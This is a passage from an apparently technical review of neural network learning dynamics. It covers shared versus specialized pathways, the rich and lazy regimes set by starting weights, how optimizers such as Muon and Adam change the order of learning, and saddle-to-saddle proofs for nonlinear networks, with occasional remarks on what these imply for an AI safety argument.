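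If a network contains both shared and separate pathways, their outputs add up, and each pathway learns only from the error that remains. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race. In the example, by the time the shared pathway has learned "all living things", a separate pathway's strength on that mode has risen from 0.001 to only about 0.0011. It then stops growing because no error remains, so a separate pathway that duplicates a shared one may never develop. Within a single pathway, by contrast, a weak mode is learned late but eventually reaches its full strength, because no other mode can correct the same error.

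The shared pathway's lead shrinks when training covers fewer routes. With K output domains for each input domain, the same substitution shows that the shared pathway is K × M^(1/3) times as fast as a separate pathway. For M = 10, this ratio is 22 at K = 10, 8.6 at K = 4 and 2.2 at K = 1.

### Routes the network never trained on

Sharing also lets the network handle routes it was not trained on. If a canary produces the same hidden activity in every input domain, an output domain that has learned to map that activity to the correct output can do so from any of them. In the simulation with M = 7 and K = 4, the network trained on 28 of the 49 routes and gave correct outputs on the other 21.

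In simulations with M = 10, outputs on untrained routes became reliably correct once training covered about 40 percent of the routes. Below that, error was still low on trained routes but high on untrained ones. All routes pass through the same hidden matrix, but different domains can use different directions within it, and the race only weakly favors a common direction when few routes are trained.

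Saxe and colleagues repeated the test with images. They made M versions of the inputs by rotating the images or shuffling their pixels, and M versions of the outputs by shuffling the class labels. Each task paired one input version with one output version. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave 10,000 tasks with M = 100, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave 1,600 tasks with M = 40. Each network had M linear encoders, M linear decoders and one linear hidden layer between them, and every experiment used ten random seeds. On both data sets, accuracy on untrained tasks matched accuracy on trained ones once training covered about 40 percent of the tasks. With a mildly nonlinear unit (leaky ReLU) and 1,600 MNIST tasks, about 25 percent was enough.

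These experiments show that a common solution can emerge among thousands of tasks, but the conditions favored it. Each domain was a reshuffled or rotated copy of the same data, so a common mapping was guaranteed to exist. The network received the identity of both domains through the gates, and every task had to pass through one hidden layer. For CIFAR-10, the inputs were features from a network already trained on the original photographs. The equations give only the direction of the effect. The 40 percent figure was observed in the experiments, and it held only with small starting weights.

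Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026), in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, ran a close analogue in which the network had to learn its own gates. One cue indicated which property of the stimulus to use, such as color or shape, and another indicated which finger to respond with. Three cues of each kind made nine tasks, and three of these were held back for testing. After training on three tasks that had no cue in common, all models scored about 23 to 25 percent on the held-back tasks. After training on six, a standard network scored 49 percent, and networks with learned gating or a related attention mechanism scored between 66 and 95 percent. In a larger version, where the models trained on eight of sixteen tasks, they generalized better when a chain of shared cues linked all eight. The percentage of routes is therefore an incomplete guide to generalization, since training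 on two blocks of tasks with nothing in common does little to create a representation that serves both.

### When tasks agree only in part

The routing task has one correct mapping for all routes, but real tasks often agree in some respects and conflict in others. In the gated equations, a pathway that is always on learns from a correlation matrix averaged over all the tasks. Suppose that, for the same input, an output should be 1 in seven of ten tasks and −1 in the other three, so the average is 0.4. If the common pathway finishes learning first, it outputs 0.4 in every task, and other pathways must then add 0.6 in the seven tasks and subtract 1.4 in the three. Until they do, the network's error on the three exceptions is larger than if it had learned nothing, as it was for the salmon when the network gave it a positive score for flying.

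If tasks have nothing in common, a network can learn a separate pathway for each. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024), Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues trained a linear network with two pathways on two unrelated mappings that alternated in long blocks. The network had no input identifying the current task, and gradient descent trained the gates along with the weights. When the gates adapted faster than the weights and had to stay positive and bounded, each pathway came to serve one task, and after a switch the network changed its gates instead of relearning. Specialized pathways gave the gates a clearer signal, and gates that separated the tasks protected each pathway's weights from being overwritten. Without the constraints on the gates, both pathways relearned the current task in every block.

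A single pathway can also mix shared structure with structure specific to individual items. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2024) studied data in which each item had general features, such as size and color, and a label of its own. The network could have predicted the general outputs from the general features alone. With three binary features there are eight items, and four examples would usually have been enough to learn this rule. Linear networks without separate modules never learned it in isolation on any data set in the family, because gradient descent also used the item labels to predict the same outputs. Modular networks learned it only if their architecture separated the two kinds of structure perfectly. A network can therefore learn a broad pattern early and still fail to extend it to new items.

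### Networks that set their own gates

A ReLU unit acts as its own gate because it outputs zero whenever its input is negative. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this to study which gates a network learns when none are supplied. Any ReLU network has a gated linear network that produces the same output throughout training, but the comparison is useful only if that gated network has few pathways.

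Their first example shows that shared pathways are not always learned faster. It adds a third input coordinate to the exclusive-or problem, equal to Δ for positive examples and −Δ for negative ones. Whenever Δ is above zero, the network could solve the task from the third coordinate alone. One gated network has a pathway for both positive examples and another for both negative ones. In each pathway, the first two coordinates cancel out, which leaves a singular value of Δ/2. Another gated network has a separate pathway for each example, so nothing cancels and the singular value is √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two values are equal at Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. Below that point, the shared pathways learn more slowly because the two examples in each class have too little in common. In simulations, ReLU networks behaved like whichever gated network was faster, with shared pathways above that point and separate ones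 below it.

The larger experiment presented every item in each of three contexts. Some output features were the same in all contexts, and each context also had its own features, which had to stay off in the other two. The ReLU network, which had no units specific to a single context, matched a gated network with four pathways. One pathway was always on and learned what it could without switching between contexts. The other three were each on in two of the three contexts, and together they learned the rest.

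Jarvis and colleagues call this structured mixed selectivity. "Mixed selectivity" is a neuroscience term for neurons that respond to combinations of conditions, and it is structured here because the combinations follow a regular pattern. Overlapping pathways can still produce an output for one context only. For example, suppose pathway A is on in contexts 1 and 2, B in 1 and 3, and C in 2 and 3. If A and B each contribute ½ and C contributes −½, the total is 1 in context 1 and 0 in the others. But the output in every context then depends on a balance between pathways, so changing any one pathway causes errors in two contexts.

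The fastest solution mixed shared and context-dependent pathways. A single pathway that is always on is a linear network, so it cannot turn an item's features on in one context and off in another. Jarvis and colleagues showed that the mixture learns faster than any other gated network that a ReLU network with one hidden layer could imitate on this data, including one with a separate pathway for each context. The main step in their argument is that removing an input or output feature can only lower a pathway's largest singular value, so pathways that use all the features have the advantage. They compared the last two arrangements by simulation, so the result is tied to data of this kind.

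The pattern continued with four and five contexts. With C contexts, there was one common pathway and C others, and each of the others was on in C − 1 contexts. Adding a second hidden layer made it easy to see the order in which the pathways formed. The first layer became fully shared and behaved linearly. In a typical run, the common pathway formed around epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and the context-dependent ones formed only around epoch 12,000. The timing varied considerably over 100 runs, and in some runs the network never learned the best features.

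For the safety argument, this picture is more plausible than one in which a single pathway takes over everything. The networks first learn what all contexts have in common and later learn exceptions to it. However, they were trained on small sets of items with fixed correct answers.

### Sharing and specialization in larger networks

Studies from 2026 of larger multitask networks find both shared and specialized parts. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on five arithmetic rules and measured how far each weight's influence was concentrated on one rule. The first layer stayed mostly shared. In the deepest layer, the median concentration score rose from 0.52 at epoch 1,000 to 0.88 at epoch 5,000, but only when training included a penalty on weight size that drives many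 weights to zero. Without the penalty, that layer's final score was 0.28. Late specialization fits the theory, but the first measurement was at epoch 1,000, so the data cannot show which parts formed first.

The share of units that specialize in one task depends partly on the type of unit. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compared two unrelated tasks in networks trained on eleven tasks. With softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, 74 percent of units specialized in one of the two tasks. With S-shaped tanh units, 30 percent did, but analyzing combinations of units still separated the two tasks' computations.

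In large language models, tasks in the same domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, identified the most important 0.1 percent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. The overlap was 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same domain, such as arithmetic and code, and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in its domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. If behavior is organized in the same way, a tendency may spread easily within a domain without reaching the others. The study measured finished models, so it doesn't show the order in which the parts formed.

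Common subject matter makes representations more similar. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to answer seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 cities. Models trained on two or three kinds of question developed similar internal maps even when they had no kind in common, with a similarity of about 0.85 on a scale that ends at 1. The models could not learn one kind of question, whether two line segments cross, on its own, but they could learn it alongside any other. However, a representation that serves every task does not guarantee that a model will integrate new knowledge into it. When Park added 100 invented cities to the model trained on all seven kinds of question, it could use what it learned about them from questions about angles to answer other kinds, but not what it learned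 from questions about distances.

Pathway counting may not predict how quickly weights change in such models, because it concerns gradients rather than the final updates. Early in the training of a language model with 410 million parameters, Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, found that neurons shared by two grammar tasks received 2.25 to 2.73 times as much gradient as neurons for a related third task. The weights of both groups still changed by about the same amount, because the optimizer rescales each update. Which pathway learns first can also depend on the initial weights. In a linear network with two hidden units, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, showed that a large enough initial imbalance between a unit's input and output weights lets that unit learn the whole task before the other begins.

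## How starting weights and optimizers decide whether the order appears

The formulas for the order of learning assume small starting weights and plain gradient descent. With large starting weights, a deep linear network learns strong and weak modes at almost the same time. Some widely used optimizers remove the order even when the weights start small.

### How large weights remove the delay

In a two-layer network, a mode's strength a follows the equation τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), so it grows slowly while a is small. This delay separates the learning of weak and strong modes in time. A mode whose starting value a₀ is already near its final strength s has almost no delay.

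In the four-item example, raising a₀ from 0.001 to 0.1 cuts the time the strongest mode takes to reach half strength from 2.72τ to 0.95τ, and cuts the time for the two weakest modes from 6.21τ to 1.39τ. When a₀ is 0.25, the two weakest modes start at half strength, while the strongest takes 0.55τ to get there.

Networks usually start from random weights, and then large weights need not give a large a, because the positive and negative contributions of different hidden units mostly cancel. The delay disappears anyway, since the speed of a mode depends on the size of the weights and not on their product. The growth factor is really c² + d², where c and d are the two layers' strengths on the mode, and it equals 2a only when they match. Let k be half the absolute value of c² − d², which stays constant during training. Then c² + d² equals 2√(k² + a²), and

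τ da/dt = 2√(k² + a²)(s − a).

If k is much smaller than s, the mode follows nearly the same S-shaped curve as before. If k is much larger than s, the square root stays close to k throughout, so every mode approaches its final strength at the same relative rate, as in a one-layer network. Researchers call the first extreme the rich regime and the second the lazy regime. The network's internal features (the hidden activity that each item produces) change substantially in the rich regime but hardly at all in the lazy regime, where the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

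The table gives half-learning times for the four-item example when every mode starts at a = 0.

| k | s = 1.32 | s = 0.87 | s = 0.5 | Weakest time ÷ strongest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.98τ | 4.30τ | 6.91τ | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.21τ | 1.59τ | 2.15τ | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.32τ | 0.33τ | 0.34τ | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.035τ | 0.035τ | 0.035τ | 1.00 |

By k = 1, which is about the size of the modes themselves, the order has almost gone.

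### Weight scale, width and output scaling

The same number also accounts for the width of the network and the scaling of its output. Suppose p hidden units carry a single mode, with weights cᵢ and dᵢ, and the network divides its output by a constant Z. Define

a = (c₁d₁ + … + c_p d_p)/Z  and  q = (c₁² + d₁² + … + c_p² + d_p²)/(2Z).

Gradient flow keeps q² − a² constant. With one unit and Z = 1, this constant is the k² from before, and with many units a obeys the same equation with its right side divided by Z. If the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², then in a wide network

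k ≈ pσ²/Z.

Individually small weights can therefore have a large combined effect. With 100 units, Z = 1 and weights of about 0.1, k is about 1, which is enough to remove most of the order in the example. With 10,000 units, the weights would have to be about 0.001 to bring k down to 0.01.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, solved this one-mode network for any starting weights and showed that the regime depends on the ratio of the starting weights' overall size to the target, roughly k/s. During training, each unit's sum cᵢ + dᵢ grows about 14-fold when k/s is 0.01, by 55 percent when k/s is 1, and by 5 percent when k/s is 10. Larger weights, more units and smaller targets push a network toward the lazy regime, and dividing the output by a larger constant pushes it away from that regime.

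In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues tested output scaling in practical networks. They used a standard scaling that makes the amount of feature learning independent of width, then divided the output by a constant γ. In the one-mode model with weights of variance 1, this gives Z = γp and k = 1/γ. They varied γ from 0.00001 to 100,000 in several kinds of image classifier, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and drew fresh data for every batch. At small γ the networks were lazy. At large γ the loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. With enough training, large-γ networks usually matched or beat those with γ = 1.

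Stagewise learning therefore also occurs in nonlinear networks and on larger data sets. But we cannot tell from a step in the loss which pattern the network has just learned, so these loss curves alone cannot show that it learned shared patterns first.

### Between the two regimes

The equation with k treats each mode separately. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the whole two-layer network, including the changing directions of its weights, for any degree of imbalance between the layers. They assumed that the imbalance is the same in every direction, so that W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the hidden layer is as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. When the starting weights line up with the modes, the solution reduces to one curve for each mode, which is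 S-shaped if the layers are balanced. If the layers are very unbalanced, the learned fraction of every mode approaches 1 − e^(−2kt/τ), which does not depend on s.

A network can also be in both regimes at once. Tu and Aranguri (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, found that linear networks can be lazy along modes below a certain strength and rich along modes above it. The square root in the equation shows how this can happen. While a is below k, the mode's growth rate depends mainly on k, and once a exceeds k, the mode's own growth makes it grow faster. In a mode with s well below k, a never reaches k. With k = 1, modes of strength 100 and 10 reach half strength at 0.026τ and 0.15τ, while modes of strength 0.1 and 0.01 both reach it at 0.35τ. In data whose modes differ greatly in strength, a network could learn the few strongest in order and all the others together.

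An unbalanced network may still form a representation that related items share, even without learning its modes in order. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, taught them a new feature of one item and tested whether they extended it to similar items. Balanced networks did, and so did networks with much larger output weights than input weights, although these learn their modes at nearly the same time. Their small input weights still took on the structure of the task. Networks with much larger input weights than output weights did not extend the new feature.

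*Get rich quick* (2024) shows that linear networks learn features rapidly only when their layers are balanced, but in nonlinear networks, an imbalance that makes the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning.

### Starting scale on the routing task

Saxe and colleagues repeated the routing task with starting weights of different scales. In this task, a network trains on only some of the routes between input and output domains. Every network reached zero error on the trained routes, but only those with small starting weights also gave correct outputs on the untrained routes.

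The difference arose in the hidden layer. When the weights started small, the loss fell in steps, and each item came to produce similar hidden activity across domains. The loss fell smoothly from large weights, and each domain kept the random hidden patterns it started with. Those patterns were rich enough for the network to fit each trained route with little change, so training did not make them similar across domains. The results were similar on the image versions of the task. Good performance on trained tasks therefore doesn't show that a network has found what the tasks share.

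Large starting weights can even make a network learn specifics before general structure. In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. Nam and colleagues interpret this as a late move from the lazy regime, where the network memorizes, to the rich regime, where it finds the rule. They cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues in which scaling down the network's output removed the delay, both for handwritten digits and for a small transformer that learned modular addition.

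### Noise in the gradient

Practical training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that this noise mostly affects when the network learns each mode, rather than the order. They trained a six-layer linear network on a task with five modes. It learned the modes in decreasing order of strength with or without noise, but took longer to learn each one with noise.

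Their formula for the noise suggests why. In a two-layer network with correct labels, the variance of the noise along a mode is proportional to

(η/b) × a²(s − a)²,

where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. A mode that has barely started receives almost no noise, so noise is unlikely to lift a weak mode out of turn. The noise peaks when the mode is half learned and vanishes when it is complete. With errors in the labels, completed modes keep fluctuating around their final values. The derivation requires balanced weights that stay aligned with the modes, but the order also survived in simulations that did not impose these conditions.

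### Muon gives every mode the same step

Unlike noise, a change of optimizer can affect whether strong modes are learned first. Gradient descent takes larger steps in directions where the gradient is larger, so it learns strong modes faster. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, removes that advantage. For each weight matrix, it takes the singular value decomposition of the gradient, G = USVᵀ, and aims for an update of UVᵀ, so that every direction with a nonzero singular value gets a step of the same size. In practice, Muon approximates this with a faster calculation and averages over recent gradients.

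*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and NanoChat, Andrej Karpathy's low-cost chat model, among the models trained with Muon. It also cites the GLM-5 developers' finding that Muon works better when applied to each attention head separately.

For the theory, Dragutinović and colleagues use a simplified Muon with an exact decomposition and no averaging. In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero and in line with the modes, both layers' strengths on every unfinished mode grow at the same constant rate. If one unit of time is the time in which a layer's strength grows by 1, then

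a(t) = min(t², s).

All modes grow together, and each stops at time √s, when it reaches its own s. In the four-item example, the two weakest modes finish first, at time 0.71. "Animal or plant" finishes at 0.93 and "all living things" at 1.15. The network doesn't go through long plateaus, which helps explain why Muon trains quickly.

Simplified Muon also makes different mistakes during training. Gradient descent for a time gives the salmon a positive score for flying, while simplified Muon gives it a score of −0.26 at time 0.71. By then the network has fully learned the difference between birds and fish, but it gives all four items a score of only 0.38 for growing, the one feature they all share.

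The shared pathway loses its lead for the same reason. In the routing task, that lead comes from a larger gradient, and simplified Muon discards the gradient's size and keeps only its directions. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with seven input and seven output domains. They trained each input domain with two output domains, which covered 14 of the 49 routes. The networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, ordinary gradient descent on batches of data) and with simplified Muon both fitted the trained routes perfectly. The SGD network also got the untrained routes right, and its hidden matrix had a rank of about 4, the number of items. The simplified Muon network had memorized the trained pairs separately, so it did poorly on the untrained routes, and its hidden matrix had a much higher rank.

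This routing experiment did not use full Muon, but another experiment did, in which small transformers learned to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in equal steps. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test sequences used a step of −2. The transformer trained with SGD handled −2 almost as well as 2, but the one trained with Muon did not.

However, SGD lost its advantage when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced the squared-error loss with cross-entropy. It also did so when they added either layer normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer, or fully connected layers. All three are standard in language models. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of optimizer can determine whether a network finds a common rule, but it gives little reason to expect SGD to find one in a full-sized language model.

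### A digit and a pixel

Learning the strongest pattern first helps only if that pattern is the right one. To test this, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so a network could classify the training images by the digit's shape, the pixel's position, or both. The tests included images without the added pixel and images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

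A convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the shape alone for longer and still favored it at the end. With full Muon, the network began using the pixel earlier and came to depend on it more. Both networks represented both clues, since a linear classifier could recover either one from the last hidden layer, but they differed in how much weight each clue had in the answer.

Making the pixel brighter changed which optimizer was more accurate on digits without it. With a faint pixel, SGD did better because the shape was the stronger clue. With a bright one, SGD favored the pixel, and Muon did better by learning both clues together. The results were similar when only 90 or 95 percent of the training images had the pixel. Neither optimizer, then, consistently favors the clue that its developers intended. In the safety argument, gradient descent would likewise favor an unwanted but broadly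 rewarded tendency if it were strong, and Muon would give that tendency less of a head start.

### What is known about Adam

Adam, long the default optimizer for deep networks, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. This also weakens the link between a mode's strength and how fast the network learns it. If each weight belongs to only one mode and the optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient, as a common simplification of Adam does, the link disappears and every mode again follows a = min(t², s).

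In an ordinary network, each weight carries parts of several modes, so Adam's rescaling mixes them, and no comparable formula is known. Three experimental results are still consistent with the simple case. On the cycle task, transformers trained with Adam or its variant AdamW also failed on the step of −2. On the digit images, Adam could do worse than SGD. Li and Li found that shared neurons in a language model received more gradient without changing more.

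Dragutinović and colleagues partly restored the benefit of gradual learning by switching on a transformer's weights a few at a time. With this schedule, AdamW learned the step of −2, although success depended heavily on the learning rate. Introducing the training sequences gradually did not help Muon.

### Which training runs should show the order

The clearest cases of this order are networks that start with small weights relative to their targets, have balanced layers and train with full-batch or minibatch gradient descent. Image classifiers with strongly scaled-down outputs may behave similarly. Wide networks without such scaling should learn most modes together, as should networks trained with Muon and, less certainly, Adam. It is doubtful that fine-tuning follows the order, even with gradient descent, because it starts from trained weights and patterns already in the network have a head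 start.

The evidence on whether large language models train in the lazy or rich regime is indirect. Atanasov and colleagues note that realistic networks change their features during training, which suggests that language models are not fully lazy, but their experiments used image classifiers and plain SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues report that instabilities still prevent training at large scale with SGD, so developers use optimizers such as Adam and Muon. A language model can therefore learn rich features without the mechanism that puts strong modes first in the linear theory.

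Shared patterns might still come first in such a model because they occur in more batches. Muon equalizes the directions within each update, but it cannot strengthen a pattern that is missing from the batch, so a rare pattern gets fewer steps than one that occurs in every batch. The routing experiment with simplified Muon excluded this effect, because every batch contained an example from each trained route.

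## What can be proved for nonlinear networks

With a nonlinear step between the layers, the training equations no longer separate into one small equation for each mode, and in general nobody can solve them exactly. Many nonlinear networks still provably have points of zero gradient at which they behave like smaller networks, and theorists can describe how some of them leave their first saddle. The full sequence of plateaus has been proved only in special cases. None of these results shows that nonlinear networks generally learn widely shared patterns first, which the safety argument depends on.

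### Small networks inside large ones

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) treats a layer as a sum of contributions from interchangeable units. A unit is a hidden neuron in an ordinary layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) in a convolutional layer, and an attention head (which mixes information from different positions in a sequence) in a transformer.

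Suppose a network with one ReLU unit has reached the best function that one unit can compute, with incoming weights u and an outgoing weight of 2. A network with two units computes the same function if both have incoming weights u and outgoing weights of 1. Its gradient is then also zero, although two units could do better. The same is true if one unit keeps the original weights and the other's weights are all zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that wherever a narrow network has zero gradient, a wider network of the same architecture has zero-gradient points that compute the same function. Under mild conditions, these points are saddles if the narrow network still makes errors.

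They also prove that a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one during training. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit with zero weights stays at zero, and ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional. If a small disturbance frees one unit from such a constraint, the network can move from the best solution with h units to one with h + 1. Repeating this gives saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which the loss stays on a plateau, drops as the network's effective width grows by one unit, and levels off again.

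A solution is "simple" here if the architecture can express it with few units. The measure is the rank of the map for a linear network, the number of kinks (places where the function bends) for a ReLU network, the number of kernels for a convolutional network, and the number of heads for an attention network.

The results on zero gradients and constrained units hold for gradient flow on any training set, in networks of any depth. They show that paths from saddle to saddle exist, but not that training follows them. To study whether it does, Zhang and colleagues analyzed two-layer networks with small random starting weights and squared error, and found two separate reasons why a network's units can come into use one at a time.

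### Plateaus from the data and plateaus from chance

The first reason comes from the linear theory. If a unit's activity is proportional to its incoming weights, the weights grow along each mode at a rate set by the mode's singular value. By the time the strongest mode has reached a normal size, the others are still at most roughly ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where ε is the size of the starting weights and s₁ and s₂ are the two largest distinct singular values. In the example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, this is about 0.09 for ε = 0.001 and 0.008 for ε = 0.000001. The units' incoming weights therefore point in nearly the same direction, so the weight matrices have low rank.

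When a unit's activity depends on the square of its incoming weights, as in a simplified form of attention called linear self-attention, chance differences in starting size mainly determine which unit grows large. Each unit grows roughly according to dv/dt = v², so a small head start becomes a large one. Suppose two units start at 0.010 and 0.005. At time 99, the first has reached 1 and the second is still at 0.0099. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would have reached 0.5 when the first reached 1. Quadratic growth therefore produces sparse weights, with one large unit and the rest near zero.

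The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the data and the network. When Zhang and colleagues made all the singular values equal, a linear network kept only its initial plateau and then learned everything at once. Linear self-attention still had several plateaus, though they were shorter. Adding heads also shortened them, because it brought the best starting values closer together. Adding units to a linear network changed little. The steps in a loss curve may therefore reflect only which units happened to start with better values.

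The evidence in this paper that ReLU and convolutional ReLU networks visit the saddles in order during training comes from simulations. Zhang and colleagues offer conjectures for activities that depend on a higher power of the weights and for the layers of deep networks. Their theory also predicts that tanh networks are an exception. The tanh function is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network starts out with nearly rank-one weights. But doubling the input to a tanh unit does not double its output, so units with proportional weights do not stay proportional. Nothing then guides the network to the saddle with one unit, and in simulations it did not visit the saddles in the usual order.

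### A full sequence for one kind of ReLU network

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives the first complete proof for a standard nonlinear network, a two-layer ReLU network whose training inputs are all perpendicular to each other. As the starting weights shrink toward zero, training turns into a series of jumps between saddles, and each jump activates one new unit. In a test with six units and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the paper's algorithm had predicted without training the network.

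The algorithm is simple enough to follow by hand. Each unit covers the examples that activate it at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its outgoing weight. It grows at the rate

√(sum of y² over the examples it covers that are not yet fitted) / n,

where y is the label and n is the number of examples. Suppose n is 64, every label is 1 or −1, unit A covers 36 examples, and unit B covers 25, of which 16 also belong to A. A grows at a rate of 6/64 and activates at time 10.7, in units of time proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale. It fits all 36 of its examples at once. B has only nine left, so its rate falls from 5/64 to 3/64, and it activates at 14.2 instead of 12.8.

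The unit that covers the most examples therefore activates first, just as a linear network learns a feature common to 36 items before one common to 25. But the examples a unit covers don't need to share anything except the sign of their labels. Their inputs are perpendicular, and the random starting weights determine which of them a unit covers. Growth also depends on the size of the labels, so a unit covering a single example with a label of 7 would grow faster than unit A.

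### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

For networks with many layers, the results reach only as far as the first saddle, where all the weights are zero. Near this saddle, the loss depends almost linearly on the network's output. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) separates the overall size of the weights from their direction. The direction settles while the weights are tiny, and then their size grows explosively along it. The optimal direction for escaping the saddle is the fastest one.

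Their main theorem is that, in the optimal direction, deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds every other by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). Ignoring a constant that depends on the data, the factor is 2 at layer 16 and 3 at layer 81. A rank-one layer passes on only one number for each example, so the deeper layers begin with a single score for every input.

The constant matters a great deal in practice. In the full statement, the share of a layer's squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

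8c / (√ℓ − c), for ℓ > c².

The constant c is κ√(2 ln κ), where κ is the size of the data times the size of the loss gradient, divided by the escape speed. One of the paper's examples uses eight points on a circle with alternating targets. At the escape speed found for three layers, κ is 16 and c is about 38. Unless deeper networks escape faster, this makes the bound uninformative until about layer 115,000. The theorem establishes a tendency, but the evidence for it at ordinary depths is experimental. When Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits, one singular value became dominant in every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second emerged later in training.

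The circle example also shows that the first step does not always have rank one. With rank one in every layer, the best escape speed is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. A solution with rank two in the first layer reaches 0.5, and wider networks found it more often. A deep ReLU network can therefore combine several features of the input in its early layers before reducing them to a single score.

### How long a smooth network waits

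*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies smooth activation functions instead, including tanh and two smooth relatives of ReLU. In linear and ReLU networks, the difference between the squared sizes of neighboring layers stays constant during training. With a smooth activation function σ, this difference can change, but only to the extent that zσ′(z) differs from σ(z). For tanh at z = 0.1, the gap between the two is about 0.0007, small enough for the rule to hold approximately until the network escapes the saddle.

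From this they derive how long the first plateau lasts. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of scale ε and the rest start at normal size. The escape time is then proportional to

- 1/Γ, for r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ, for r = 2
- 1/(Γε^(r−2)), for r = 3 or more.

With four small layers, halving their starting weights makes the plateau about four times as long. Adding more layers of normal size changes only the constant. Γ is the length of the vector you get by averaging the input times the correct output. When the network has one output, Γ is the only singular value of the input-output correlation matrix. Once its constants were set from a few runs, the formula closely predicted escape times in other runs, including some on real images.

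The second half of their result limits when a network can learn in stages. If the network has one output, everything it can detect near the saddle escapes together. For example, two perpendicular features might have strengths of 3 and 1, with inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The ratio between the network's correlations with the two features then stays close to 3 to 1 as it escapes, instead of growing. Two equally strong features that point in nearly opposite directions can also cancel, which makes Γ small and delays the escape, even if each would be easy to learn alone. Separate escapes require a correlation matrix with several singular values, and therefore a network with several outputs. Deep linear networks have the same restriction, which is easy to miss because the standard examples have many outputs.

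### After the first saddle

The provable results for linear and nonlinear networks differ most after the first escape from a saddle. For two-layer linear networks with small starting weights, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a proof that covers the whole sequence of saddles.

In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) prove a partial result for deep networks with ReLU-like units. If a network starts close enough to a saddle where some hidden units have zero weights, it stays nearby for a long time, while the weights of those units remain small but settle into a direction. In their experiments, the network then escaped and approached another saddle of the same type. They do not prove this last step, and they call the full sequence in deep networks an open problem.

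Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that deep ReLU networks go through solutions of increasing bottleneck rank. Bottleneck rank is the smallest number of values through which a network could pass all the information it needs between an early and a late stage of its computation. To prove the conjecture, one would have to show that training finds the optimal escape direction and that layers close to rank one stay that way until the next saddle. Finding the optimal direction is NP-hard in the worst case, even with one hidden layer. By the time a smooth network escapes its first saddle, its weights are too large for Rawal and DeWeese to apply the same approximation again. Directions that played no part in the first escape may then start to grow, and nobody has shown in what order.

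### Spectral bias

A network can also learn in a definite order without visiting any saddles. In the lazy regime, where its internal features hardly change, training depends on a fixed function of pairs of inputs called the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns over the inputs that training reduces independently of each other. If λ_k is the eigenvalue of pattern k, the error along that pattern falls as

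e^(−λ_k t),

with the learning rate absorbed into the time t.

Suppose the correct output is sin(x) + sin(10x), where x is a position on a circle, and each wave's eigenvalue is one over its frequency squared. Then the slow wave, sin(x), has an eigenvalue of 1, and the fast wave, sin(10x), has an eigenvalue of 0.01.

| Time | Error left in the slow wave | Error left in the fast wave |
|---|---|---|
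| 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 50 | 0% | 61% |
| 500 | 0% | 0.7% |

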